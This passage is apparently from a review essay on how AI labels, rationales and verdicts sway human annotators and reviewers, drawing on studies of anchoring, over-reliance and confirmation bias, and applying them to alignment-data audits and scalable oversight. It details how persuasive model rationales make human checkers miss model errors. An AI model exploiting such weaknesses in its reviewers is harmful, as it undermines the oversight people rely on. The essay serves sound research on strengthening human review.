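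In the second round the annotators agreed much more and used the labels in significantly different proportions and combinations. Francis and colleagues attribute the change to the model's labels and describe it as an "erosion of human subjectivity". A difference in the comments between rounds is a less likely explanation, because the model's own labels did not show a similar shift. Practice could also explain the change, since every annotator had more experience by the time the suggestions appeared, and people may settle on a common approach as they practise.

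Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo got a more reassuring result in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, a pilot study that balanced the order in which people worked with and without an AI system's suggestions. The 18 participants marked where events began and ended in videos and labelled the events, for example as "normal" or "abnormal". With the suggestions, they were 23 per cent faster on average and more consistent with one another. Yet their labels matched a human consensus about equally well in both conditions, scoring roughly 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

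The researchers concluded that the suggestions mainly helped people mark event boundaries in the same places. A group of 18 is too small to rule out a modest shift towards the AI's answers. Still, the study suggests that people can agree more without moving far from what they would have said alone. Greater agreement does not by itself show that people judged better, since they all began with the same suggestions.

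Interpreting how often people accept suggestions also requires an unaided comparison. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that experts who extracted information from text adopted a model's suggestions 60 per cent of the time, and that the suggestions cut extraction time by 25 per cent. The 60 per cent includes any suggestions that the experts would have come up with on their own, so it isn't an estimate of the model's influence.

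Researchers don't always keep the model's labels hidden after trying a blind test. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, and agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The researchers hid the model's labels for a second test, then showed them again for another 160 texts. They had deliberately given the annotators no definitions of the labels, so the annotators may have had little to rely on except their own intuition and the model's answer.

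### When following the model makes labels better

Moving towards a model's answer can make a worker's labels more accurate. A worker choosing from 20 possible labels for a long quote may forget one that fits, and a suggestion can remind them of it. The increase from 4 to 19 quotes labelled "Basing decisions on data" might therefore mean that GPT-4's suggestions led workers to apply the label where it didn't fit, or that unaided workers had missed it.

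Telling these apart requires both a group that works without suggestions and a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues had an unaided group but treated its majority vote as the correct answer. The community workers who wrote the list of themes had also labelled quotes from the discussions, and their labels might have been a better guide to what the themes meant. Francis and colleagues also had unaided labels but no answer key for opinions about housing. Gutiérrez and colleagues measured agreement with a human consensus, which can be wrong. Beck and colleagues had a reliable answer key but no unaided group.

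#### Grammar and the history of pre-annotation

Researchers in language processing have used *pre-annotation*, in which a program labels a text and people correct its output, since at least the early 1990s. One early project was the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which each word is tagged with its part of speech. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) recounts the results that the treebank's makers reported in 1993. People who tagged from scratch took twice as long as people who corrected a program's tags, disagreed with each other twice as often, and had an error rate about 50 per cent higher.

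Fort and Sagot tested how much this benefit depended on the tagging program's quality. They trained eight versions, ranging in accuracy from 66.5 to 96.4 per cent. Two annotators tagged 50 sentences from the Penn Treebank by hand, and later tagged the same sentences with suggestions, half from the best version and half from one of the weakest. Fort and Sagot compared both sets of tags with the Treebank's official ones.

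| Annotator | Program's accuracy | Annotator's accuracy alone | Annotator's accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| First | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Second | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Second | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

A simple calculation explains part of this. Let *h* be a person's accuracy when working alone, *m* the machine's accuracy, and *a* the share of items on which the person takes the machine's answer without judging it. The person's expected accuracy with suggestions is

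(1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *m*,

which is higher than *h* only if *m* is higher than *h*. The first annotator was much better than the weak program and lost 2.3 percentage points with its help, about what one would expect from accepting one tag in seven without thought. The second annotator was less accurate than the best program and gained 3 points.

The calculation predicts that the weak program would lower the second annotator's accuracy, but accuracy rose slightly. It also can't explain why the same annotator did better with the best program's help than either the annotator or the program had done alone. People choose which suggestions to accept. They can reject an obviously wrong tag and keep one that corrects their own mistake, so a person and a machine with different weaknesses can do better together. The annotators had also seen the sentences before, which may have helped.

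Fort and Sagot attributed the first annotator's mistakes with the weak program to a lapse of concentration because they were so obvious. Both annotators felt that they concentrated more without suggestions, although they also thought it was easier to overlook something that way. The best program's suggested tags cut the time for ten sentences from about 7.5 minutes to 2.5 for the first annotator, and from 11.5 minutes to 2.5 for the second.

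With the best program's suggestions, the first annotator's mistakes were also more systematic than when the annotator worked alone. They typically repeated the program's error of tagging past participles as adjectives. Unlike random mistakes, which tend to cancel out when someone counts labels over a whole dataset, mistakes in the same direction add up. The first annotator's accuracy barely changed, and an accuracy figure doesn't distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones.

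These results come from two annotators and about 25 sentences per comparison, and the reference tags were sometimes worse than the first annotator's unaided work. Larger projects have also reported benefits. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found that suggestions from a highly accurate program made the annotation of sentence structure faster and more consistent without reducing its quality. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who received suggestions were more accurate than students who did not, and they corrected many of the wrong suggestions. Some of these were easy to recognise, such as one that labelled a sentence about a fashion model who wore a protective suit on a trip as a comment on the pandemic.

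Suggestions can also keep influencing annotators after they are withdrawn. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reports signs of bias among annotators in two fields. When the suggestions stopped, the bias faded in one field and persisted in the other. If the same happened in an alignment audit, hiding the model's labels from reviewers who had worked with them for some time would not be enough to get unbiased labels for comparison.

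#### A blind test of who was right

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports the most direct test of whether human labels improve when they move towards a machine's answer. Five trained students annotated the grammar of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and a second reviewed the result. A third and a fourth each reviewed the output of a different *parser*, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the annotations they were checking. They had to approve or correct the annotation of each word, which was meant to stop them from passing over mistakes.

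This produced three corrected versions of every sentence: one that began with a person's work, one with the output of a parser called Turbo, and one with the output of another parser, RBG. Against the version that began with a person's work, each parser identified both the right connection and the right relation for about 82 per cent of words. Against the version that began with its own output, Turbo scored 89 per cent and RBG 88. Each parser also scored between 84 and 85 per cent against the version that began with the other's output, apparently because the two shared some tendencies that the reviewers had not corrected.

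The fifth student then acted as judge, ranking the competing answers without knowing their source. The judges preferred the version based on human work in 57 to 64 per cent of disagreements. On average, then, starting from a parser's answer had made the reviewers' answers worse. The comparison probably understates the effect of unblinded review, because the human version had also gone through a reviewer who could see the first person's answer.

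The damage came mainly from answers that only one parser had given. When a reviewer had approved such an answer and the human version differed, judges preferred the human version 74 to 85 per cent of the time. When both parsers had given the same answer, this fell to 52 to 58 per cent, a clear advantage only on the question of which words were connected.

This suggests that an auditor could use a second model to find suspicious labels, but agreement between models is weaker evidence for alignment data than it was for grammar. On the New York quotes, GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better, with an F1 of .62, than either matched the unaided crowd. Both models may have picked out themes that people missed, or both may have applied the labels in a way the community workers never intended. Berzak and colleagues could ask trained judges to settle such disputes because grammarians have detailed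 rules for how words connect. To test a label such as "harmful" the same way, a developer would need judges who know what the guideline's writers meant and who haven't seen the model's answers.

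## Does showing the model's reasoning help reviewers catch its mistakes?

A label can change people's answers even without an argument for it. Seeing the model's rationale as well might help reviewers notice where its reasoning went wrong, but theories of deference differ on whether it would. According to the cost-benefit account, a rationale helps when it makes a mistake quicker to find, as the highlighted routes did in the maze experiments. But if the selective-recall account of anchoring is right, a rationale could make reviewers worse at catching mistakes, because it would bring to mind even more facts that favour the label.

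A rationale also has several parts. One for the flatmate message might include a quotation of the word "dishonest", an argument that the word humiliates the recipient, a repeat of the verdict "harmful" and a statement that the model is 90 per cent confident. Most experiments compare a complete explanation with none, so they can't separate the effects of these parts. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran an experiment that can at least partly separate them, although it tested fact-checking and not alignment labels.

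### Taking an explanation apart

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to check single sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. One representative sentence, from an answer about green lakes, says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Workers could search the web before deciding whether a sentence was accurate. The correct answer for each of the 1,918 sentences was the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking.

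The workers' AI assistant was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. The assistant's *confidence* was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority, so it could range from 50 to 100 per cent.

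The assistant was right on 87.7 per cent of all the sentences, while individual workers without help were right on 75.1 per cent. People did better only where the assistant was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was at most 62 per cent, the assistant was right 60.5 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of unaided workers was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Jain and colleagues proposed sending these 280 sentences to people and accepting the assistant's verdict on the rest. They cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who worked on verifying a model's labels, as another example of dividing work according to how reliable the AI is likely to be.

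The next experiment tested what people should see when they check those 280 sentences. One group of workers had no help, and nine other groups each saw a different display. The simplest contained only search results, and another added the quotations the assistant had selected as evidence. Six used different combinations of the assistant's reasoning (which always came with the evidence), its verdicts and its confidence. The last presented one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The researchers warned workers in several places that the assistant could mislead them.

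To measure over-reliance, Jain and colleagues looked only at sentences the assistant had got wrong, and compared workers who had its help with workers who didn't. The workers without help showed how many mistakes people make alone, which couldn't be measured in the emissions experiment because everyone saw a suggestion. The researchers also reduced every rating to "accurate" or "inaccurate", so a correct rating on one of these sentences always contradicted the assistant's. Accuracy on these sentences is therefore also a detection rate for the assistant's mistakes.

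### What workers missed

Only the display with search results and quoted evidence made workers significantly more accurate overall. It improved their accuracy where the assistant was right and did not measurably reduce it where the assistant was wrong. When workers also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, they were even more accurate where the assistant was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided workers where it was wrong.

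| What workers saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The 45 per cent is an estimate that follows from the other figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy on the 280 sentences.

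Workers who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts caught fewer of its mistakes than unaided workers did. The assistant was wrong on about 111 of the 280 sentences. At the rates in the table, an unaided worker would catch 68 of those errors, a worker with evidence 71, and a worker with reasoning and verdicts only 50. The last column doesn't show this loss because reasoning and verdicts also prevent false alarms. An unaided worker would wrongly contradict the assistant on about 49 sentences, and a worker with reasoning and verdicts on about 24. Their overall scores were therefore similar, at 67 and 70 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

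This trade-off matters to an auditor who treats disagreement as a sign of error. The worker shown reasoning and verdicts would disagree with the assistant on about 74 sentences, so the auditor would estimate an error rate of 26 per cent, when the true rate was almost 40 per cent. The unaided worker would disagree on 42 per cent, which is much closer, although many of those disagreements would be the worker's own mistakes.

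When the assistant was right, seeing its reasoning and verdicts prevented about half of the mistakes workers would otherwise have made. When it was wrong, seeing them led workers to miss about a quarter of the answers they would otherwise have got right. Workers could therefore tell good explanations from bad ones to some extent, but the bad ones still made them less accurate.

People also over-relied significantly on the assistant when it gave only a verdict and a confidence score, without any reasoning. This is surprising because the score on these sentences was never above 62 per cent, and the assistant's display described even 65 per cent as "low".

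Jain and colleagues found no significant over-reliance among workers who saw a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict, but that isn't strong evidence that these displays are safe. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, each group did somewhat worse than unaided workers, by between 4 and 8 percentage points on a rough conversion of the published coefficients. At least one of these results only just missed the usual threshold for significance, and the largest estimate was almost the same as the one for a verdict with a confidence score, which was significant.

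Selecting quotations for the evidence display seems to have helped, since search results without them left accuracy at 69 per cent, but the difference between the two displays was not significant. Because the assistant chose the quotations, a worker who relies on them is not judging independently in the sense of the formula given earlier, even if the worker's verdict is more often right.

#### Money, practice and a second opinion

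Workers spent longer on a sentence with any of the displays than without one, so those who over-relied on the assistant were not just rushing. Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make people more careful, by promising some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct. Among workers without help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong from 61 to 67 per cent. But among workers offered the bonus, those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than those without help. The bonus didn't remove over-reliance, even though it was larger than the one in the emissions experiment and didn't require anyone to beat the other workers.

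The two opposed cases did not cause significant over-reliance, but workers who saw them were right only 65 per cent of the time, slightly but not significantly less often than workers without help. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped reading, since the display contained twice as much text as the next longest. The assistant had also not been trained to argue both sides. The paper cites earlier studies in which contrasting explanations reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject good advice. A better-written pair of cases might improve accuracy, but this experiment didn't test one.

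In a third wave of experiments, the researchers opened the task to everyone who had taken part before. Unaided workers were right 74.1 per cent of the time on the 280 low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3 per cent in the second wave. Showing workers evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered it to 70.0 per cent, a significant drop. Accuracy would fall by roughly that much if workers accepted the assistant's verdict without thought on three sentences in ten.

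A company that audits alignment data might employ the same reviewers for months, so the third wave may be a better guide to their work than the second. Once people have learned to do a task well, a weaker model's help is less likely to improve their work and more likely to harm it. But this result depends on the model being weaker. On the sentences where the assistant was confident, it was extremely accurate, so a worker who followed it would usually have been right.

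Fact-checkers can also consult outside evidence, which reviewers of alignment labels often lack. A fact-checker can use a web page to settle whether nitrogen feeds algae, but the only evidence about the flatmate message is the message itself and the guideline. Quoting either could help a reviewer spot a mistake, but it could not settle whether "harm" includes embarrassment. On a question like that, most of a rationale is argument.

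### Arguments without new facts

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, studied how arguments written by a language model affect people's judgments of common sense. They took 100 questions from two tests for language models, one about social situations and the other about general knowledge, and selected the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one argument that the answer was plausible and another that it was implausible.

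One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o's supporting argument is that a bedroom is private and quiet, and its opposing argument is that people in many households share one. Neither argument contains any information about the person. Each only draws attention to circumstances that would make the answer more or less likely.

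Online workers rated the answers from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). For each answer, five workers saw the supporting argument, five saw the opposing one and five saw both, which produced 3,000 ratings. Palta and colleagues compared these with ratings of the same answers from an earlier study, in which people saw no arguments. The table shows the change in the average rating, first for the social questions and then for the general knowledge questions.

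| Argument on the screen | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Opposing | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

The largest changes came from arguments against correct answers. On the social questions, these arguments lowered the average rating of a correct answer from 4.1, just above "likely", to 2.7, below "plausible".

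The strangest result is that supporting arguments lowered the ratings of correct answers. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as their listeners need and no more. When someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", listeners may wonder why it needs defending and take the speaker to mean that it is plausible at most. A long defence of an obviously correct label might make a reviewer suspicious in the same way.

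The ratings may have shifted simply because people use the middle of the scale more when they have more to read. That would lower the ratings of good answers and raise those of bad answers, whatever the argument's content. Palta and colleagues point out that this can't explain all their results, because opposing arguments further lowered the already low ratings of wrong answers. It could still explain part of the effect of supporting arguments. On the social questions, the overall change in ratings with a supporting argument fell just short of statistical significance.

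For wrong answers, supporting and opposing arguments moved ratings by almost the same amount in opposite directions. Ratings for correct answers were already high and had much more room to fall than to rise, so the table might make opposing arguments seem more convincing than supporting ones. The length of an argument made hardly any difference to its effect.

Like the opposing arguments in this experiment, a rationale for the label "harmful" gives reasons to reject a message that many people would otherwise accept. The experiment suggests that a model could raise doubts about such a message without misquoting it or adding facts. But the experiment measured ratings on a five-point scale, and a person can find a message a little more troubling and still label it "not harmful".

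### Reasons to reject a proposal

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested what written reasons add to a yes-or-no recommendation in funding decisions. They worked with MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with social aims. The 228 evaluators, including 72 experts, screened 48 real proposals for improving access to health care and made 3,002 decisions. They made some decisions without AI, some with only a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale, which the researchers call a "narrative".

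In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early analysis of the experiment, the researchers found that evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. On objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, evaluators followed GPT-4 about equally often with and without a rationale. But on subjective criteria, which require personal judgment, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale.

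That difference may be the most relevant result for alignment labels, because deciding whether a message is harmful under a loosely worded guideline is much like applying the subjective criteria. If the result carries over, rationales will influence reviewers most on questions of interpretation, where reviewers also find errors hardest to check.

The 2025 conference version reports that evaluators with AI help were 19 per cent more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased reliance on the AI but did not improve decisions further. Agreement rose most when the rationales were persuasive and consistent across criteria, so Lane and colleagues suggest that evaluators treated a coherent story as a sign of a sound decision.

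A newer analysis is less favourable to rationales. According to an August 2026 summary, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, evaluators who saw GPT-4's recommendation agreed with it about 75 per cent of the time, with or without a rationale, compared with 54 per cent for those without AI help. Recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the decisions of four human experts, which were the standard for correctness, but recommendations with a rationale did not. The trade magazine iStart reports the same result in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, and quotes the researchers as saying that rationales failed to improve decisions "despite inducing higher compliance".

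Rationales increased compliance mainly with recommendations to reject, while overall agreement with the model was about 75 per cent with or without them. Evaluators who read a reason for rejecting a proposal were more likely to reject it, including when the four experts thought it should go through. They also let through fewer proposals that the experts would have turned down. A rationale can therefore change which mistakes people make without much changing how often they agree with the model.

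The analyses differ on whether evaluators who saw rationales did better than those with no AI, but in both versions they did no better than evaluators who saw only a recommendation. The experts' decisions are also an imperfect standard, since the four experts could have overlooked a good but unusual idea. Alignment auditors have much the same problem, because their standard is usually other people's judgment.

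Some evaluators used the rationales critically. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked on its advice more often were also more likely to overrule it, particularly if the advice came with a rationale. Clicking may not have caused the scepticism, since people who already doubted the advice had more reason to examine it. Still, the pattern is consistent with rationales helping people who want to check them and have facts to check them against.

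### When explanations help

Other experiments support the idea that the task makes a difference. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing picture to work out from a pattern. People answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after they saw the answer, and was 49 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation, which had not made them more accurate.

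The results were very different on logic questions from the LSAT, the admissions test for American law schools. Cohen and colleagues divided 80 people into four equal groups and gave each person ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 per cent of the questions right, while those who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT got 72.5 per cent right, more than the AI's 60 per cent. The group with explanations accepted more of the AI's correct answers (89 per cent instead of 63). They also replaced more of its wrong answers with the right one (47.5 per cent instead of 27.5), which matters more for an audit.

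A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a person who reads "this follows from the second rule" can look at the second rule. An explanation of a visual puzzle must describe shapes in words, and comparing the description with the picture may take as much work as solving the puzzle. The turn-by-turn directions in the maze experiments had the same weakness.

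The LSAT result is good evidence that a rationale can be better than a bare label. But no group worked without the AI, so the result doesn't show that people did better on the questions the AI got wrong than they would have alone. Even with the explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers. Each group also had only 20 people. Explanations written by experts helped less than ChatGPT's, so the quality or style of the writing probably matters too.

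The LSAT questions are fairly similar to alignment labeling when reviewers can apply a rule step by step. For example, if a guideline states that any answer containing a home address is harmful, a rationale can point to the address and the rule. The comparison is weaker when the label depends on how a word such as "harm" is defined, because a reviewer can follow every step of an argument and still not know whether it started from the right definition.

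#### Bad reasons in plain view

A rationale might also help with definitions by revealing which one the model used. The label "harmful" on the flatmate message doesn't show the reviewer that the model counts embarrassment as harm. A rationale that mentions embarrassment would let the reviewer object, if they remember that the guideline is about injury, crime and serious abuse.

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found something similar when people acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions about which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-white, people were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonus depended on loans being repaid, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Reviewers who receive a fee for every label might also prefer not to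 look for reasons to disagree with the model.

The lenders could immediately recognise discrimination as a bad reason, but a slightly broad reading of "harm" is harder to spot. The model's stated reason may also not be what led to its label. Lane and colleagues describe GPT-4's rationales as plausible stories that fit a recommendation, rather than accounts of how the model produced it. A reviewer could reject a correct label because of a bad rationale, or accept a good rationale for a label the model had produced for other reasons.

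Developers can also choose which explanations people see. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes a system that selects from several model-written analyses of a decision, such as predicting someone's income or whether a defendant will reoffend. The system was significantly more likely to select an analysis that supported the AI's recommendation when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong. Ordinary rationales lack this safeguard, because a model asked to explain its label will argue for it whether the label is right or wrong.

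#### Reasoning without the label

Another option is to show reviewers the model's reasoning but not its label. *ReasonScaffold* (Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026) tested this on 500 remarks from conversations. Annotators first decided on their own whether each remark was positive, negative or neutral, or whether it expressed an opinion. They then read a model's reasoning about each remark and were told to change their answer only if the reasoning pointed out something they had missed or clarified a borderline case.

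Agreement between annotators rose sharply while very few labels changed. Sudheendra and Srivastava measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two people agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. Kappa rose from .76 to .98 for sentiment and from .73 to .85 for opinions, although annotators revised only about 1 per cent of their labels. Sudheendra and Srivastava conclude that the reasoning helped people resolve a few ambiguous cases without taking over their judgment.

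These figures depend on very few remarks. For sentiment, the revision rate was 0.74 per cent, or fewer than four labels per annotator. Two typical annotators could therefore have settled at most about seven disagreements, which would raise *p*<sub>o</sub> by about 1.5 percentage points. Kappa can rise by .22 after such a small change only if *p*<sub>e</sub> is above .93, which requires more than 96 per cent of the remarks to have the same label, presumably "neutral". When there is so little to disagree about, a few revisions can raise kappa sharply.

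The experiment also can't show whether annotators moved towards the right answer or towards the model's, because Sudheendra and Srivastava did not measure accuracy. They acknowledge that the reasoning may have given annotators a shared bias. They argue against anchoring by pointing out that people changed labels in both directions, such as from positive to negative and the reverse. But anchoring would also produce changes in both directions if the model's reasoning supported a positive label for some remarks and a negative label for others.

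Even when the label is withheld, people may be able to infer it from the reasoning. Someone who reads that a remark is an "indirect complaint" can guess that the model labeled it negative. The reasoning also came with examples the model had written to show how it distinguished the categories. In an alignment audit, reviewers would learn the model's definition of "harmful" from such examples while deciding whether that definition was right. The annotators had chosen their answers before they saw the reasoning, which may be why they changed so few of them.

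### Which part does the persuading?

Only the fact-checking experiment varied the parts of an explanation separately, and it found no sign that quoted evidence misled people. On sentences the assistant got wrong, showing either a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict may have lowered workers' accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. Showing both lowered it by about 16 points. That is at least as large as the two separate effects added together, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that each made the other more harmful. Adding a confidence score to the combination made no clear difference.

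An argument can influence people even without a label. Palta and colleagues showed their workers only arguments for or against an answer, with no label or rating from the model, and the average ratings moved by as much as 1.4 points on a five-point scale. But at least some of the arguments stated their conclusion outright. The one against "bedroom" begins by calling it an implausible choice, so it may have influenced workers much as a label would. The length of the argument hardly mattered in that experiment, while in the funding decisions people agreed more with rationales that were persuasive and consistent. Together, these results suggest that a coherent argument for a single answer is the most persuasive part of a rationale, particularly when the question calls for judgment and the reader has few facts to check.

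Quotations might mislead reviewers more in alignment data than they did in fact-checking. In fact-checking, the assistant quoted outside sources, and a worker could open the page to read the rest. A model that explains why the flatmate message is harmful has only a few lines to quote from. If it quotes the word "dishonest" but leaves out the unpaid £600, its argument that the message is harmful rests mostly on that selection.

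## Can a reviewer who has seen the answer still check it?

In several of these experiments, people spent only about a minute on each item. Professional reviewers may have more time, so the results may not show whether a careful reviewer can read a model's answer and then check it properly. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people about 20 minutes and web access to check each answer. The questions were unrelated to alignment, but the researchers recorded how sure people were before they saw the model's answer, after they saw it, and after they tried to check it.

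### Twenty minutes of research

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, most of whom had no professional background in law or medicine, and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). Each had two possible answers, and the freelancers followed the same steps every time.

1. They read the question and moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was.
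2. They read an answer and a supporting argument from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and moved the slider again. The researchers had told them that the model was right most of the time but not always.
3. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and set the slider a final time.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One of the 48 questions was which Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. GPT-4's argument was that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". Its first suggestion for checking the answer was to look up the exact meaning of *klaku*.

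Each freelancer did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question. Those with this guidance got 73 per cent of the questions right and those without it got 74 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Anyone who simply accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75 per cent.

The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives separate results for two waves of freelancers. Among the 67 in the first wave, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse, scoring 72 per cent against 74 for those without it. The researchers had asked this wave to spend any leftover time verifying specific claims in the model's answer. They dropped that request for the 39 in the second wave and offered them $15 for almost every correct answer. The guidance made no clear difference in the second wave, but so many things had changed that we can't attribute the improvement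 to the money.

Ten more freelancers did the research without AI help and also got 73 per cent right on average. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, ranging from 50 to 90 per cent, and the best two beat all 106. The group was small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. Still, the scores of those who saw the model's answers would be this close together if most of them ended up following those answers.

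### Why checking made people more confident

The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and still more confident after their research. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. The guidance made them a little less sure of the right answers but no more suspicious of the wrong ones.

People can reasonably become more confident after a search that finds nothing wrong, but only slightly. Suppose a freelancer is 75 per cent sure of the model's answer, and a search turns up a contradiction for 20 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. The freelancer should then be 78 per cent sure if the search finds nothing and 43 per cent sure if it finds a contradiction. Averaged over the wrong answers, confidence should therefore fall from 75 to 71 per cent, but the real freelancers' confidence in the wrong answers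 rose.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. They asked the freelancers to explain their reasoning, and many wrote that they had become more confident in the model's answer because they had found nothing against it. One freelancer gave the wrong answer to a question about evidence law, deciding that a statement was admissible because it met several exceptions to the hearsay rule. The freelancer "saw no reasoning" for the other option.

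An argument for a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so a reviewer who checks them one by one will keep finding that the model is right. Similarly, a reviewer could confirm that the flatmate message contains the word "dishonest" and feel surer of the label "harmful", even though the word's presence doesn't show whether embarrassment counts as harm.

Confirmation bias may not explain all of the increase. Another freelancer admitted that they didn't understand the legal question and had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This person knew their research had failed and relied on the model's track record instead. Deferring to a model that is usually right is a sensible way to answer a hard question, but it adds nothing to an audit. Search results may also have favoured some of the wrong answers, regardless of what people had seen beforehand. To separate these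 explanations, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some people to do the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

Poor guidance probably made things worse. For each of the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, a specialist judged whether each of its six suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, only 39 per cent would, rising to 55 per cent among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. One freelancer described checking GPT-4's answer by researching each of its own suggestions, and found that the results agreed with the answer.

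Recchia and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results, because they tested lay people on specialised subjects, with two possible answers and very simple forms of help. They think confirmation bias might be weaker where checking is easier or the judges are experts. Most alignment labels are easier for an ordinary person to understand than a question about surgery, but few reviewers get 20 minutes per label.

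The researchers also raise a problem that hiding the answer might not solve. Reviewers who think they can predict a model's answer, and believe the model is usually right, may lean towards that answer without having seen it. The experiment didn't test this. In an alignment audit, it could affect people who have worked with the same model for months and know how it tends to interpret the guideline.

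### Answering what you know and accepting the rest

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an influential earlier paper, had more hopeful results. It studied scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. People who could question an unreliable chatbot while answering two sets of difficult questions did substantially better than either the chatbot or people working alone, which suggested that they could use its answers while catching its mistakes.

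Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and suggest that part of this result may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answer to the rest. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. They did best when they asked it nothing. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Longer conversations should have helped if people had been catching mistakes by questioning the chatbot.

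A little arithmetic shows how that strategy can beat both partners without any checking. Let *k* be the share of questions the person knows and *m* the model's accuracy on the others. The pair's accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*) × *m*.

Suppose a person knows 40 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, scoring 55 per cent alone. The model gets 60 per cent right, both on the questions the person knows and on those the person doesn't. If the person uses the model's answer whenever they don't know their own, they score 40 + 36 = 76 per cent without examining any of the model's arguments.

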